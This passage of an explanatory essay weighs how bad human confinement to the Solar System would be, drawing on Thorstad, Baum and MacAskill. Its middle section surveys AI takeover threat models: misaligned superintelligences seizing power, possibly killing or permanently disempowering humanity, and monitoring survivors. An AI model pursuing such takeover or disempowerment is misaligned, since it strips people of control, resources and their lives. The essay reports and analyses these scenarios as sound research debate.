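| 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 9 in 10²⁰ |

Confinement destroys at most 1 − 1/*R* of the expected value, even if settlement was certain. When settlement is worth only twice as much as confinement, the loss is at most half, so confinement never counts as a catastrophe at α = 50%. Someone who believes in a low ceiling on value can therefore deny that confinement is a catastrophe without knowing how likely settlement was. The last row is roughly the linear view, on which even a tiny chance of settlement makes confinement a catastrophe. Whether to expect a large or small *R* depends on a separate dispute about how good the best futures would be.

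A risk of extinction doesn't affect these results if it is the same with and without confinement, because it scales every expected value by the same factor. But confinement might make humanity safer. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving without a ban on interstellar travel and is certain to survive with one. If *p*(*R* − 1) is 1, the ban halves the value of surviving and doubles the chance of it, so the expected value stays the same.

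A fixed threshold can also miss a loss that comes in stages. Suppose that with *R* = 1,000 and an even chance of settlement, ten governments in a row each make a decision that cuts the remaining expected value by 40%. The expected value falls from about 500 to about 3. At α = 50%, none of the ten decisions is an existential catastrophe, although together they destroy more than 99% of the expected value.

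### Can staying at home be an event?

These calculations assume that something happens to confine humanity. Greaves observes that we would naturally call founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an event, but that never founding one is a "non-event in the literal sense". Space settlement could then be a eucatastrophe even though failing to achieve it would not be a catastrophe. She adds that an event that made settlement much less likely, as a ban might, could still count as a catastrophe.

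This avoids having to say that the most likely existential catastrophe is one in which nothing much happens. In the first worked example, the most likely future was that today's world carries on, and its value was 99.999% below the expected value. Most people would find it more natural to call that a great missed opportunity for humanity.

The restriction affects only the label, though. On a totalist view, a civilisation that neglects to build starships loses as much as one whose rulers destroy them. People who looked only for catastrophes to prevent might overlook the first civilisation's problem. The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues more generally that the standard vocabulary draws people away from thinking about expected value.

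Convergence Analysis likewise distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which may be slow and may not look like a disaster, from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. A civilisation that could leave at any time but never did would keep its potential without using it well for a very long time. Galaxies would move out of its reach so gradually that no single date would stand out as the catastrophe.

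### What humanity can realistically expect

To use the expected-future baseline, we need some idea of which futures are likely. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes four broad kinds of trajectory. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays much as it is now. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. A technological transformation trajectory would put it on a fundamentally different course, and an astronomical trajectory would take it beyond its home planet and into the accessible parts of the cosmos. A civilisation confined to the Solar System might follow an astronomical trajectory only as far as the outer planets.

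Baum and colleagues doubt that anything like the status quo can last into the distant future. The warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Major extinctions have been frequent enough that today's civilisation would probably face another before then. Agriculture and industry have already transformed human life, and technology is now changing quickly. Long-term survival may require a transformation or a move into space.

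They also consider that they may be underestimating the status quo. Modern civilisation may be unusually good at surviving disasters, and the great technological breakthroughs may never come. But they think it at least as likely that people overestimate how durable their civilisation is, because they live inside it.

The length of time involved supports their conclusion. If a lasting transformation had only a one-in-a-million chance of starting in any given year, the chance of going a billion years without one would be about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. The status quo would stay level only if something held it in place, such as a world government that suppressed new technology for hundreds of millions of years. "Today's world continued" therefore isn't a good forecast, though it can still serve as a standard of comparison.

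The worked example gave that future a 70% chance, so we should check whether the result holds without it. If the whole 70% is reassigned to extinction, the expected value stays at about 100,100, because nearly all of it came from the 10% chance of settlement. If the 70% is split equally between extinction and settlement, the expected value rises to about 450,000. Confinement, with a value of 1,000, is about 99% below the expected value in either case. The result depends far more on the chance of settlement than on how long the present state of the world can last.

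Catastrophes don't always reduce that chance to zero. Parfit's argument depended on the survivors of a nuclear war recovering, and Baum and colleagues discuss what recovery would take. Survivors might find farming books in libraries, and they would have modern grains, which are much more productive than those of the first farmers. But they might also find exhausted soil and depleted reserves of phosphorus, a crucial fertiliser. People seem to have had modern mental abilities for about 300,000 years. That period included three warm intervals between ice ages, and people developed agriculture in only one of them. Baum and colleagues treat one in three as a rough starting estimate of how often such an interval suits agriculture, but say the data are too sparse for reliable conclusions.

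A comparison with the status quo also depends on whose welfare counts. Baum and colleagues note that people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and that factory farms may cause so much suffering that the total value of today's world is negative. If so, continuing it would be worse than extinction, unless people found another way to produce meat.

### If the danger never ends

Many researchers who worry about extinction expect an enormous future if humanity avoids it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction is hard to reconcile with such a future. He cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 2008 survey of conference participants whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 19%. If the risk is that high every century, humanity probably won't survive for long.

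His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v*, that the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving the next *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ. Multiplying each future century's value by the chance of reaching it, then adding up the results, gives the future an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is only four times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand times if the risk is 0.1%.

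Thorstad then asks how much it would be worth to reduce the risk in this century alone. Removing it completely would raise the chance of reaching the next century by *r*. If humanity reaches that century, it and everything after it are worth *v*/*r* in expectation. Multiplying the two gives *v*, or one century's value, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

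He also allows for growth, so that later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. The hundredth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one in the linear version and 10,000 times as much in the quadratic version. His formulas give these expected values, in multiples of the present century's value.

| Risk of extinction per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
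| 20% | 4 | 20 | 180 |
| 2% | 49 | 2,450 | about 243,000 |
| 0.2% | 499 | about 250,000 | about 249 million |

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but his model also applies to confinement. Settling even our own galaxy would take at least tens of thousands of years. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting 30,000 years is about 1 in 10²⁹. If settlement brought no benefits before then, *p*(*R* − 1) would be only about one in a billion, even with *R* at 10²⁰. A pessimist with a linear view of value could then regard the whole cosmic endowment as a negligible part of the expected future, in which case confinement would not be a catastrophe.

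The result changes if expansion adds value sooner. Suppose value would stay at today's level under confinement but grow linearly from now under expansion. At a risk of 20%, confinement reduces the expected value from 20 to 4, a loss of 80%. With quadratic growth, the expected value falls from 180 to 4, a loss of 98%. These comparisons favour expansion, because a confined civilisation could also grow for a long time by using more of the Sun's light. But they show that a short expected future doesn't by itself make confinement harmless.

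Pessimists can reply that the risk won't stay high. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought a civilisation that survives its dangerous new technologies might become safe. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in each century after that. Even with no growth, the expected future is then worth about 641 times the present century instead of 4. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries instead of a tenth of one.

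If humanity became safe only by spreading to other stars, confinement would be a catastrophe even if nobody valued the extra territory. It would leave the risk at 20% forever and reduce the expected value from 641 to 4. But two centuries is very little time to settle other stars, and distance wouldn't protect people from every danger, since a hostile AI could probably follow them.

Thorstad says that the time of perils hypothesis is not well supported. But an unlikely hypothesis can still affect the expected value. If we give this one only a 10% chance and otherwise expect a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth about 68 centuries. About 95% of that value comes from the time of perils hypothesis, even though we think it is probably false.

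For confinement, such doubts are enough only if the chance of settlement is very small, at most about one in a thousand with *R* = 1,000 and α = 50%. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, and humanity an even chance of settling the universe if it is true, puts the chance of settlement at 0.5%. Confinement would then still destroy 83% of the expected value. Thorstad's arguments would have to justify near-certainty that humanity will never settle space, which is harder than showing that the case for a safe future is weak.

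### If there are too few people to fill the stars

Bostrom's estimates of the lives at stake assume that people, or digital minds, would fill the space available. In another 2023 paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that calculations like these neglect population dynamics. A region that could support a trillion people will hold that many only if people have enough children.

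Current trends don't suggest that they will. In more than half of all countries, women have too few children to replace the population, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, all future generations combined would be only three times as large as the present one. Their only use for a second star would be to make each person richer.

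A low population would therefore reduce the value of settlement as well as the total value of the future. If about 10 billion people would live with or without settlement, *R* is close to 1 and confinement loses little value, unless much greater wealth makes their lives much better.

One reply is that a small group could change the trend. If a group of 80 million people and their descendants grew by 1% a year, it would number 1.7 trillion after a thousand years, whatever everyone else did. But each generation would have to keep wanting large families, and children often don't share their parents' wishes about family size.

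Digital minds would be a bigger change, as Thorstad recognises, because a civilisation could copy them instead of raising them. Human birth rates might then be a very poor guide to the long-run population. If such growth increased power use by 1% a year, a civilisation would need the Sun's whole output after about 3,100 years, and confinement would begin to limit it then.

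## AI scenarios in which humanity keeps a small share of the universe, 2022–2026

In most of the cases so far, a government or humanity's own lack of interest kept people at home. Since 2022, researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have also discussed how AIs could take control of the world, spread through the universe for their own purposes and leave humanity a small part of it. This outcome is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but other agents, usually AIs, hold nearly all the resources. It differs from the other forms of confinement because those agents still settle the universe.

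### Why an AI might leave people alive

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, has long argued that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. It could kill us without hating us, just to use our planet's matter and energy for something else.

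Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that AIs might irreversibly disempower humanity, but thought Yudkowsky was far too confident. In a comment under that post, Christiano put the risk of losing control of the universe this way at about 20%. He treated human extinction as a separate event and thought it was a bit less likely.

Humanity could survive without controlling most of the universe, because keeping humans alive would take few resources. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a forum post, describes Christiano's view that AIs could plausibly be somewhat nice to us, as humans are somewhat nice to animals.

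In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative, Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate how much misaligned AIs would lose by keeping humans alive. He assumes that the AIs have already seized effectively all power and that their industry would kill everyone by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart. But he thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and would reduce the resources they could eventually use by well under a billionth. Ord's figures support the resource estimate. If one part in 5 billion of the affectable volume becomes unreachable each year, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion.

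An AI would therefore need to care about us only very slightly to spare us. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would care at least that much, because of their training or because other civilisations would give them something in return for looking after us. But he thinks there is about a 20% chance that such slight concern wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be in a hurry, or racing each other, or might never get round to something that mattered so little to them. That leaves about a 70% chance that AIs would care about us and that this would protect people from their industry.

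People could also die because killing them made the takeover easier, or because the AIs wanted to alter them beyond recognition. Given all these causes, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that every human would die if a takeover happened. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected death toll from a takeover is therefore about half of all living people (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

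### Whether cheapness is enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave us Earth's sunlight just because it is a tiny share of the Sun's output. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and a billionaire won't give you $77 just because he would never miss it. Yudkowsky argues that trade wouldn't save us either, because a superintelligence could probably produce more with that sunlight than we could. He points out that people sent horses to glue factories when it wasn't profitable to keep feeding them.

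As the analogy shows, being able to spare something easily is not a motive for giving it away. But a billionaire has to turn down strangers partly because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas the AIs would have only one humanity to look after.

The main disagreement is over whether AIs would have any motive to leave humanity a share. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making a highly capable AI care about us a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals. An AI might care about something that only resembles human welfare. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI running crude simulations of humans who praise it around the clock, and thinks there is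 at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care about us even a little.

Greenblatt's estimates look reasonable if slight concern for humans is a common by-product of training on human writing, but Soares has the better argument if that concern has to match what we value very closely. Nobody can yet test whether either condition holds.

The same commenter gives an example of an AI that would spare people but give them almost nothing. Suppose it counts killing a person as −1, a star in human hands as +10, and a star in its own hands as +1,000. To avoid killing 8 billion people, it would give up as many as 8 million stars, so it gives up the Solar System. But it never offers humanity a second star, because it would get a hundred times as much from using that star itself.

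AIs with more general goodwill would probably leave humanity much more than one star. By Ord's count, a trillionth of the stars in the affectable universe is one billion to 100 billion stars, about as many as a galaxy has. AIs would leave humanity just the Solar System only if they cared whether people live but hardly cared how much people have.

### Disempowerment as the likely outcome

Vladimir Nesov thinks current AI development is heading towards something like this. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that the survivors would probably live well. People usually drive a species to extinction because preserving it would mean giving something up, and farm animals suffer because people extract something valuable from them. Advanced AIs would have no use for humans, so they would have no reason to run anything like a factory farm. To treat us well, they would only need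 to care about us as much as we might care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us wouldn't want to die out or suffer if we could easily prevent it.

On Nesov's account, a shortage of matter and energy would be the survivors' one lasting hardship. The AIs could solve nearly every other problem for them, because little else would be scarce for a superintelligence that already has the technology.

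One commenter replies that this outcome is fragile, because AIs that valued us slightly less would let us die out, and AIs that valued us slightly more would share real power. The example with the stars suggests that the outcome could be quite robust. The AI in that example would still spare the Solar System if it cared eight million times less about each human life, and caring more about people's lives wouldn't make it give them more stars. The commenter's worry applies better to AIs with a single level of concern for everything humans want.

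More seriously, "humanity survives" may not mean that anyone alive today survives. Nesov accepts that an AI that devotes few resources to humanity could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He counts this as preserving the future of humanity, but Greenblatt would count it as extinction because he excludes people newly created by AIs. On a person-affecting view, it is hard to see how replacing us would make up for our deaths.

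In a later comment, Nesov put the chance of permanent disempowerment or extinction at 90–95%, and at more than 95% if anyone builds a superintelligence by 2050. He put the chance of extinction alone at 10–30%. The difference, roughly 60–85%, is the implied chance that humanity survives with a tiny share. He thinks the only straightforward way to avoid this is a lasting pause in developing advanced AI.

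Nesov uses "baseline" in his title to mean this likely outcome, but he measures the loss against the much larger share of the universe that humanity could have had, which is close to the best-achievable baseline. He points out that people can describe the same outcome by saying that humanity will be "OK" or that it is doomed to permanent disempowerment. He worries that people who want to believe humanity will survive may overestimate the chance of disempowerment, while people who doubt that AIs would share the universe may underestimate the chance of a really good future. As an exercise, he suggests assuming that disempowerment is impossible, so that humanity either dies or gets a large share. People who hope for survival must then hope that AIs will be generous, and people who doubt that AIs will be generous must expect extinction.

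Forum users were still linking to his essay in January and February 2026, in arguments over whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

### A happy Solar System on a scale of outcomes

In 2022, Soares and Rob Bensinger proposed a scale for comparing futures. They apply it to our "universe-shard", the part of the universe we could reach before cosmic expansion or the defended borders of an advanced alien civilisation stopped us. For some of their benchmarks, they imagine filling that region with computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

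| Outcome | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as filling the region with glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience |
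| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region, but not the worst possible |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

They don't place a flourishing Solar System on this scale, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. Suppose everything outside the Solar System is empty, or full of machines that have no experiences and produce nothing of value.

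On a linear view, this future is better than an empty region but far worse than Pretty Good, which makes it some kind of Meh. It uses only one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight, so it would have to get 10²⁰ times as much value from each unit of energy to match a universe full of fairly happy people. By Bostrom's figures, one star could support about 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, which is surely a lot of conscious experience. But if "a lot" means a noticeable share of what the region could hold, the Solar System's share is too small to count, and its future belongs in Unconscious Meh, along with a universe made entirely of paperclips.

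The result is odder on a bounded view. Under the earlier formula, a civilisation with the resources of *R* Suns achieves *R*/(*R* + *K*) of the maximum value. If *K* is a twentieth of a Sun, a flourishing Solar System achieves just over 95% of the maximum and counts as Strong Utopia. If *K* is a tenth of a Sun, it achieves 91% and falls straight into Conscious Meh, because Weak Utopia and Pretty Good are both empty categories on this view. Their benchmarks are a universe full of merely human civilisations and a universe full of fairly happy people, and either would have so many resources that it came very close to the maximum. No future could lose 5% of the value and still match either benchmark.

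The scale therefore works best for people who think a future with many more good lives is much better. Someone who judges a future by its average quality of life could rate a magnificent Solar System as Weak Utopia or higher, whatever lies outside it.

Sean Herrington (2025), in *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, uses something closer to that standard. He lists twelve broad outcomes in order of preference and is willing to judge a world by how happy he estimates the average person in it will be. For worlds in which AIs take over without killing everyone or making life worse than death, he asks whether people would on average be better off living there than in 2025. If so, he calls the outcome a takeover with positive effects and ranks it seventh; if not, he calls it AI tyranny and ranks it eighth.

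Herrington's test compares a future with the status quo, and a happy Solar System under AI control easily passes. He still ranks that future below a world in which humanity never builds superintelligence, which he puts third, so passing the test doesn't make a takeover desirable. But his test doesn't count the unused galaxies. On Soares and Bensinger's scale, the same future could be barely distinguishable from an empty universe.

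### What counts as doom

The choice of baseline also affects the probability people give for an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom). The table compares three people's estimates for narrow and broad kinds of disaster. Christiano published these figures in 2023.

| Forecaster | Narrow outcome | Broad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 11% that most humans die because of an AI takeover | 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI |
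| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes | 25% that all humans die, given a takeover | 100% that humans lose power, given a takeover |
| Nesov | 10–30% that humanity dies out | 90–95% that it dies out or keeps only a tiny share |

Christiano also put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, a figure not in the table. He could therefore have given 11%, 22% or 46% as his probability of doom, depending on which outcome counted as doom.

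Journalists and campaigners often blur these distinctions. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted Christiano as giving a "10-20 percent chance of AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead", and presented it as a warning about the end of humanity. If most but not all humans died, the survivors might recover, as Parfit stressed in his comparison of two nuclear wars. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, has published a list of well-known people's estimates, including one for an AI takeover and another for extinction within 30 years if nobody regulates AI. The group warns that the definitions differ, but readers may still compare the numbers.

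Writers define "extinction" differently. Greenblatt defines it as every human dying within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. Herrington's category for everyone dying covers any outcome in which more than 99.9% of people die, which could leave about 8 million alive. These survivors would have a good chance of rebuilding if the AIs left them alone, though Herrington expects that in many of these worlds the AIs would eventually replace them with solar panels.

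Some philosophers deliberately group extinction with disempowerment. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that by 2100 AI will have caused the "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction". Extinction is only an example here, and the claim would also be true if AIs ruled over billions of contented people. A reader who remembers only the example will think Dung predicts that everyone will die.

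The same ambiguity affects surveys of experts. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who publish on AI. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%.

The word "similarly" makes the question ambiguous, because whether permanent but comfortable disempowerment is as severe as extinction depends on the baseline. The two outcomes are almost the same when compared with the whole cosmic endowment, but opposites when compared with life today. Two people using different baselines could both expect a 20% chance of extinction and a 72% chance of comfortable disempowerment, which are within Nesov's ranges, and one could truthfully answer 92% and the other 20%.

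Another question in the same survey made the problem worse. It asked respondents to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). A respondent who expected AIs to take over and treat humans very well could put that future in the best category here and still count it as disempowerment in the other question.

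We also shouldn't read too much into the exact percentages. AI Impacts asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans failing to control AI. This is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster overall, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. Mentioning a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. A future survey could reduce the confusion by asking separately about extinction, loss of control with worse lives than today, and loss of control with better ones.

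The wording matters less to people who mainly care about the distant universe. Greenblatt thinks that raising the estimated chance of extinction, given a takeover, from 10% to 90% shouldn't change most people's plans much, because humanity loses most of the future either way. But one participant in the wider debate worried that people who heard that AIs might be slightly kind could conclude that they had a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a very long and pleasant life, and prefer those odds to dying of old age. Christiano replied that a 50% chance of AI killing everyone is practically as alarming as a 95% chance, and a much more reasonable guess.

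### Fewer resources

"Disempowerment" combines at least three complaints, and someone can accept one without the others. The simplest is that humanity would have less to use.

Nesov is concerned with how far humanity can develop, not only with how many planets it gets. He uses "the future of humanity" to mean everything that develops out of modern civilisation, which may eventually include few biological humans or none. People alive now could in principle develop into minds the size of a star, but they would need a star to do it. He compares what they might get instead to a server rack. They might be very happy there, but they could never grow into the equals of the AIs around them.

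Humanity would run out of energy sooner if it kept only a small share of the universe. Nesov points out that this share becomes even smaller once the stars have burned out, which limits how long people and civilisations can last. A civilisation that saved its energy could last much longer than the Sun, but a fixed amount of matter would still limit how much thinking it could do.

This complaint is strong for someone who wants to become a star-sized mind or live for trillions of years. Most people have never wanted either, though perhaps only because it has never been possible. One participant in the debate said they would gladly take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including themselves and their loved ones, over a 99% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of anything at all. That choice is sensible for someone whose hopes are mostly for people they know. It is a terrible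 choice if value grows linearly with resources, because a 1% chance of getting the reachable universe is then worth far more than anything 100 million people could have.

### Loss of self-government

Humanity could have plenty of resources and still have no say in its own future. If AIs gave us ten galaxies but decided everything important that happened in them, the complaint about resources would be much weaker, but the complaint about self-government would be just as strong. If humanity instead governed itself around one star, with nobody else in the universe, it could complain about its lack of resources but not about a lack of self-government.

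AIs that spared us would probably want to watch us. Soares thinks that disassembling humans would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. If so, any AI that kept us alive would also have to monitor us or permanently restrict what we could build in some other way.

Nesov thinks this needn't feel like coercion. He notes that humans obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet those laws don't override their will. AIs could likewise shape the world around us and leave our decisions to us. But AIs, unlike the laws of physics, would have plans of their own and could change their minds. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. On this view, the slave of a gentle master is unfree, and so would be the inhabitants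 of a happy Solar System.

The loss of everyday control might count against the good outcomes too. Nesov expects that if humanity has a long-term future at all, it will live under the governance of superintelligence, whether AIs seized power or people successfully gave them the right goals. If he is right, that loss is no reason to prefer one of these futures to the other. They could still differ in whether people chose the arrangement and whether they could ever change it.

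### Who uses the rest

If humanity were confined to a small part of an otherwise lifeless universe, almost all the stars would go unused, but after an AI takeover the AIs would use them, and the value of the endowment would depend on how.

Suppose humanity holds a share *h* of the resources, and AIs get *q* units of value from resources that would have given humanity one unit. On a linear view, the future has *h* + (1 − *h*)*q* times the value it would have had if humanity had used everything. If humanity keeps only the Solar System, *h* is about 10⁻²⁰.

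| How well AIs use the rest (*q*) | Value compared with human settlement |
|---|---|
| As well as humans would | 100% |
| A thousandth as well | 0.1% |
| Not at all | One part in 10²⁰ |
| They create slightly more suffering than happiness (*q* = −0.001) | −0.1% |

In the second row, the AIs contribute 10¹⁷ times as much value as the entire Solar System. The expected value is the same 0.1% if the AIs have a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the universe as well as humans would, and the universe is otherwise worth nothing. On these assumptions, whether humanity keeps the Solar System hardly affects the total.

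Soares thinks *q* would probably be close to zero. He argues that consciousness depends on accidents of human evolution that are unlikely to happen again in AI training. He gives about a 90% chance that, if engineers built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He calls guesses like this rough and unstable, and there is no settled theory of consciousness to check them against. Someone who thinks consciousness comes from certain kinds of information processing, in brains or in computers, could reasonably expect many more of these AIs to be conscious. Being conscious would not guarantee them good lives, since they could still suffer or spend their time on almost nothing of value.

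Soares wants humanity to build sentient machines and befriend them, and he thinks that meeting aliens would probably make the future better, even though people would have less of the universe to themselves. But if humanity's region turned out to be three times as rich as an alien neighbour's, he thinks we probably shouldn't give up a third of our stars to make the regions equal, because the aliens would probably do less of value with them.

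Nesov's definition allows for worthy successors. It counts very alien AIs as part of the future of humanity only if people who properly understood them would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of it. If AIs that met this condition controlled the universe, that wouldn't count as disempowerment. But there could also be AIs whose lives were valuable in ways that humans would never come to endorse, and a totalist should count those lives too.

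The takeover could be unjust even if the AIs' lives are valuable. A stolen painting may please the thief as much as it pleased its owner, but the owner still has a complaint. Humanity never owned the galaxies, so its complaint is stronger if the AIs also took its freedom or killed people to get them. Someone with a person-affecting view can make that complaint on behalf of people alive today without giving any weight to distant AIs that don't exist yet.

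*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a forum post, gives further reasons to care what AIs value even if humans lose control of them. Such AIs might meet alien life and treat it well or badly, and people today may be able to make it less likely that the AIs have actively terrible values. The post's current best guess is that influencing these futures matters less than influencing those in which humans stay in control, though it describes this guess as historically very unstable.

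## Scoring futures as a fraction of the best achievable, 2025–2026

Humans could also stay in control of their future and still achieve very little of what was possible. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill tries to measure how far short they might fall. His colleague Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays. The series uses the best-achievable baseline, scoring each future as a fraction of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, with extinction as zero.

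MacAskill separates two ways of improving the future. One is to increase Surviving, the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, for example through extinction. The other is to increase Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity survives. He thinks the chance of surviving is above 80%, but that a surviving humanity would on average achieve less than 10% of the value it could.

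Suppose the chance of survival is exactly 80% and surviving futures are worth exactly 10% of the best achievable, which gives an expected score of 8%. Removing every threat to survival would raise the score by only 2 points, because the extra futures would also be worth 10% each. Making all the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it by 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as complete safety. The ratio is very sensitive to the estimates, and at 99% and 1% it would be 9,801.

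These figures measure how much the future could be improved, but not how easy it would be to improve it. MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to influence, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important. He also points out that a world that barely escapes extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, which makes saving it less valuable than it first appears.

Happy confinement could count as a failure to survive or a failure to flourish, depending on whether people chose it. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, even if nobody dies. If people chose to stay in the Solar System and lived exactly as the disempowered would, they would have survived but might score badly on flourishing. That low score could come from a long series of missed opportunities, without a catastrophe in Greaves's sense.

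### The gamble behind the scores

Soares and Bensinger sorted futures into named bands, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse score them by comparison with a gamble. They give near-term extinction a score of 0 and the best feasible future a score of 1. A future scores *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and 1 − *p* of extinction, so one exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble scores 0.5. They call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5 and a eutopia, their word for a near-best future, if it scores above 0.9.

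This method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They proved that numbers can represent a ranking of gambles if the ranking meets four conditions.

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that changing the odds can't balance it against others.
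- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when we mix the same chance of some third outcome into both.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the theory to what is morally better rather than to what anybody wants. They admit that completeness is a very substantial assumption, because some moral views can't compare every pair of futures.

The top of the scale is the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by someone much better informed than we are. If humanity had less than a one-in-10,000 chance of settling other stars, the best feasible future could be one confined to the Solar System, and a happy civilization there could score close to 1 even on a linear view. An expected-value calculation would still count that remote chance.

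### Common-sense utopia

To test intuitions about the scale, Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia". At any time, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that this society stays within the Solar System, so it illustrates how good a future confined there could be.

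The two authors conclude that such a world probably scores low, though they accept that this is far from obvious. Many people would expect it to score well above 0.5. If it doesn't, a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of such a world.

They argue that a society can have a terrible flaw without noticing it. Many past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. Today, opponents of abortion consider the more than 70 million abortions a year a catastrophe, and people who care about animals think the same of the tens of billions that live miserably on farms. A rich and happy society might own digital minds that deserved freedom, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural. It might also be too small, which nobody would notice if having more people didn't benefit those already alive.

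But whether the items on this list count as flaws depends on which moral view is right, and some of them are opposites. Theories of well-being disagree, for example, about whether a universe full of blissful machines would be a great success or a waste. Someone who thinks that human happiness and freedom are nearly all that matters can reject most of the list and give common-sense utopia a high score.

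The flaws do more damage if value is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. MacAskill gives an example with six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If the society raised its one weak factor from 0.03 to 0.9, the product would rise to 0.64.

In another version of the model, each of five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

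*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical post, calls it a major mistake to limit factors to between zero and one, because humanity could easily produce a future of negative value. But allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, since the product of two negatives is positive. The series mostly sets negative futures aside to study how to improve good ones. MacAskill tentatively thinks bad things like suffering deserve four to ten times as much weight as good ones. If so, by the formula given earlier for Gottlieb's question, settling the universe would add value only if the share of miserable lives stayed below a limit of 9% to 20%, depending on the weight.

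The same post argues that MacAskill understates his conclusion, because with hundreds of factors the average future might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of the best, and improving it would seem astronomically more important than survival. But in the model with random factors, perfecting one factor doubles the expected value no matter how many others there are, while removing a 20% risk of extinction raises it by a quarter. Improving the future becomes astronomically more important than survival only if people could perfect many factors at once.

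### Linear value and two kinds of ceiling

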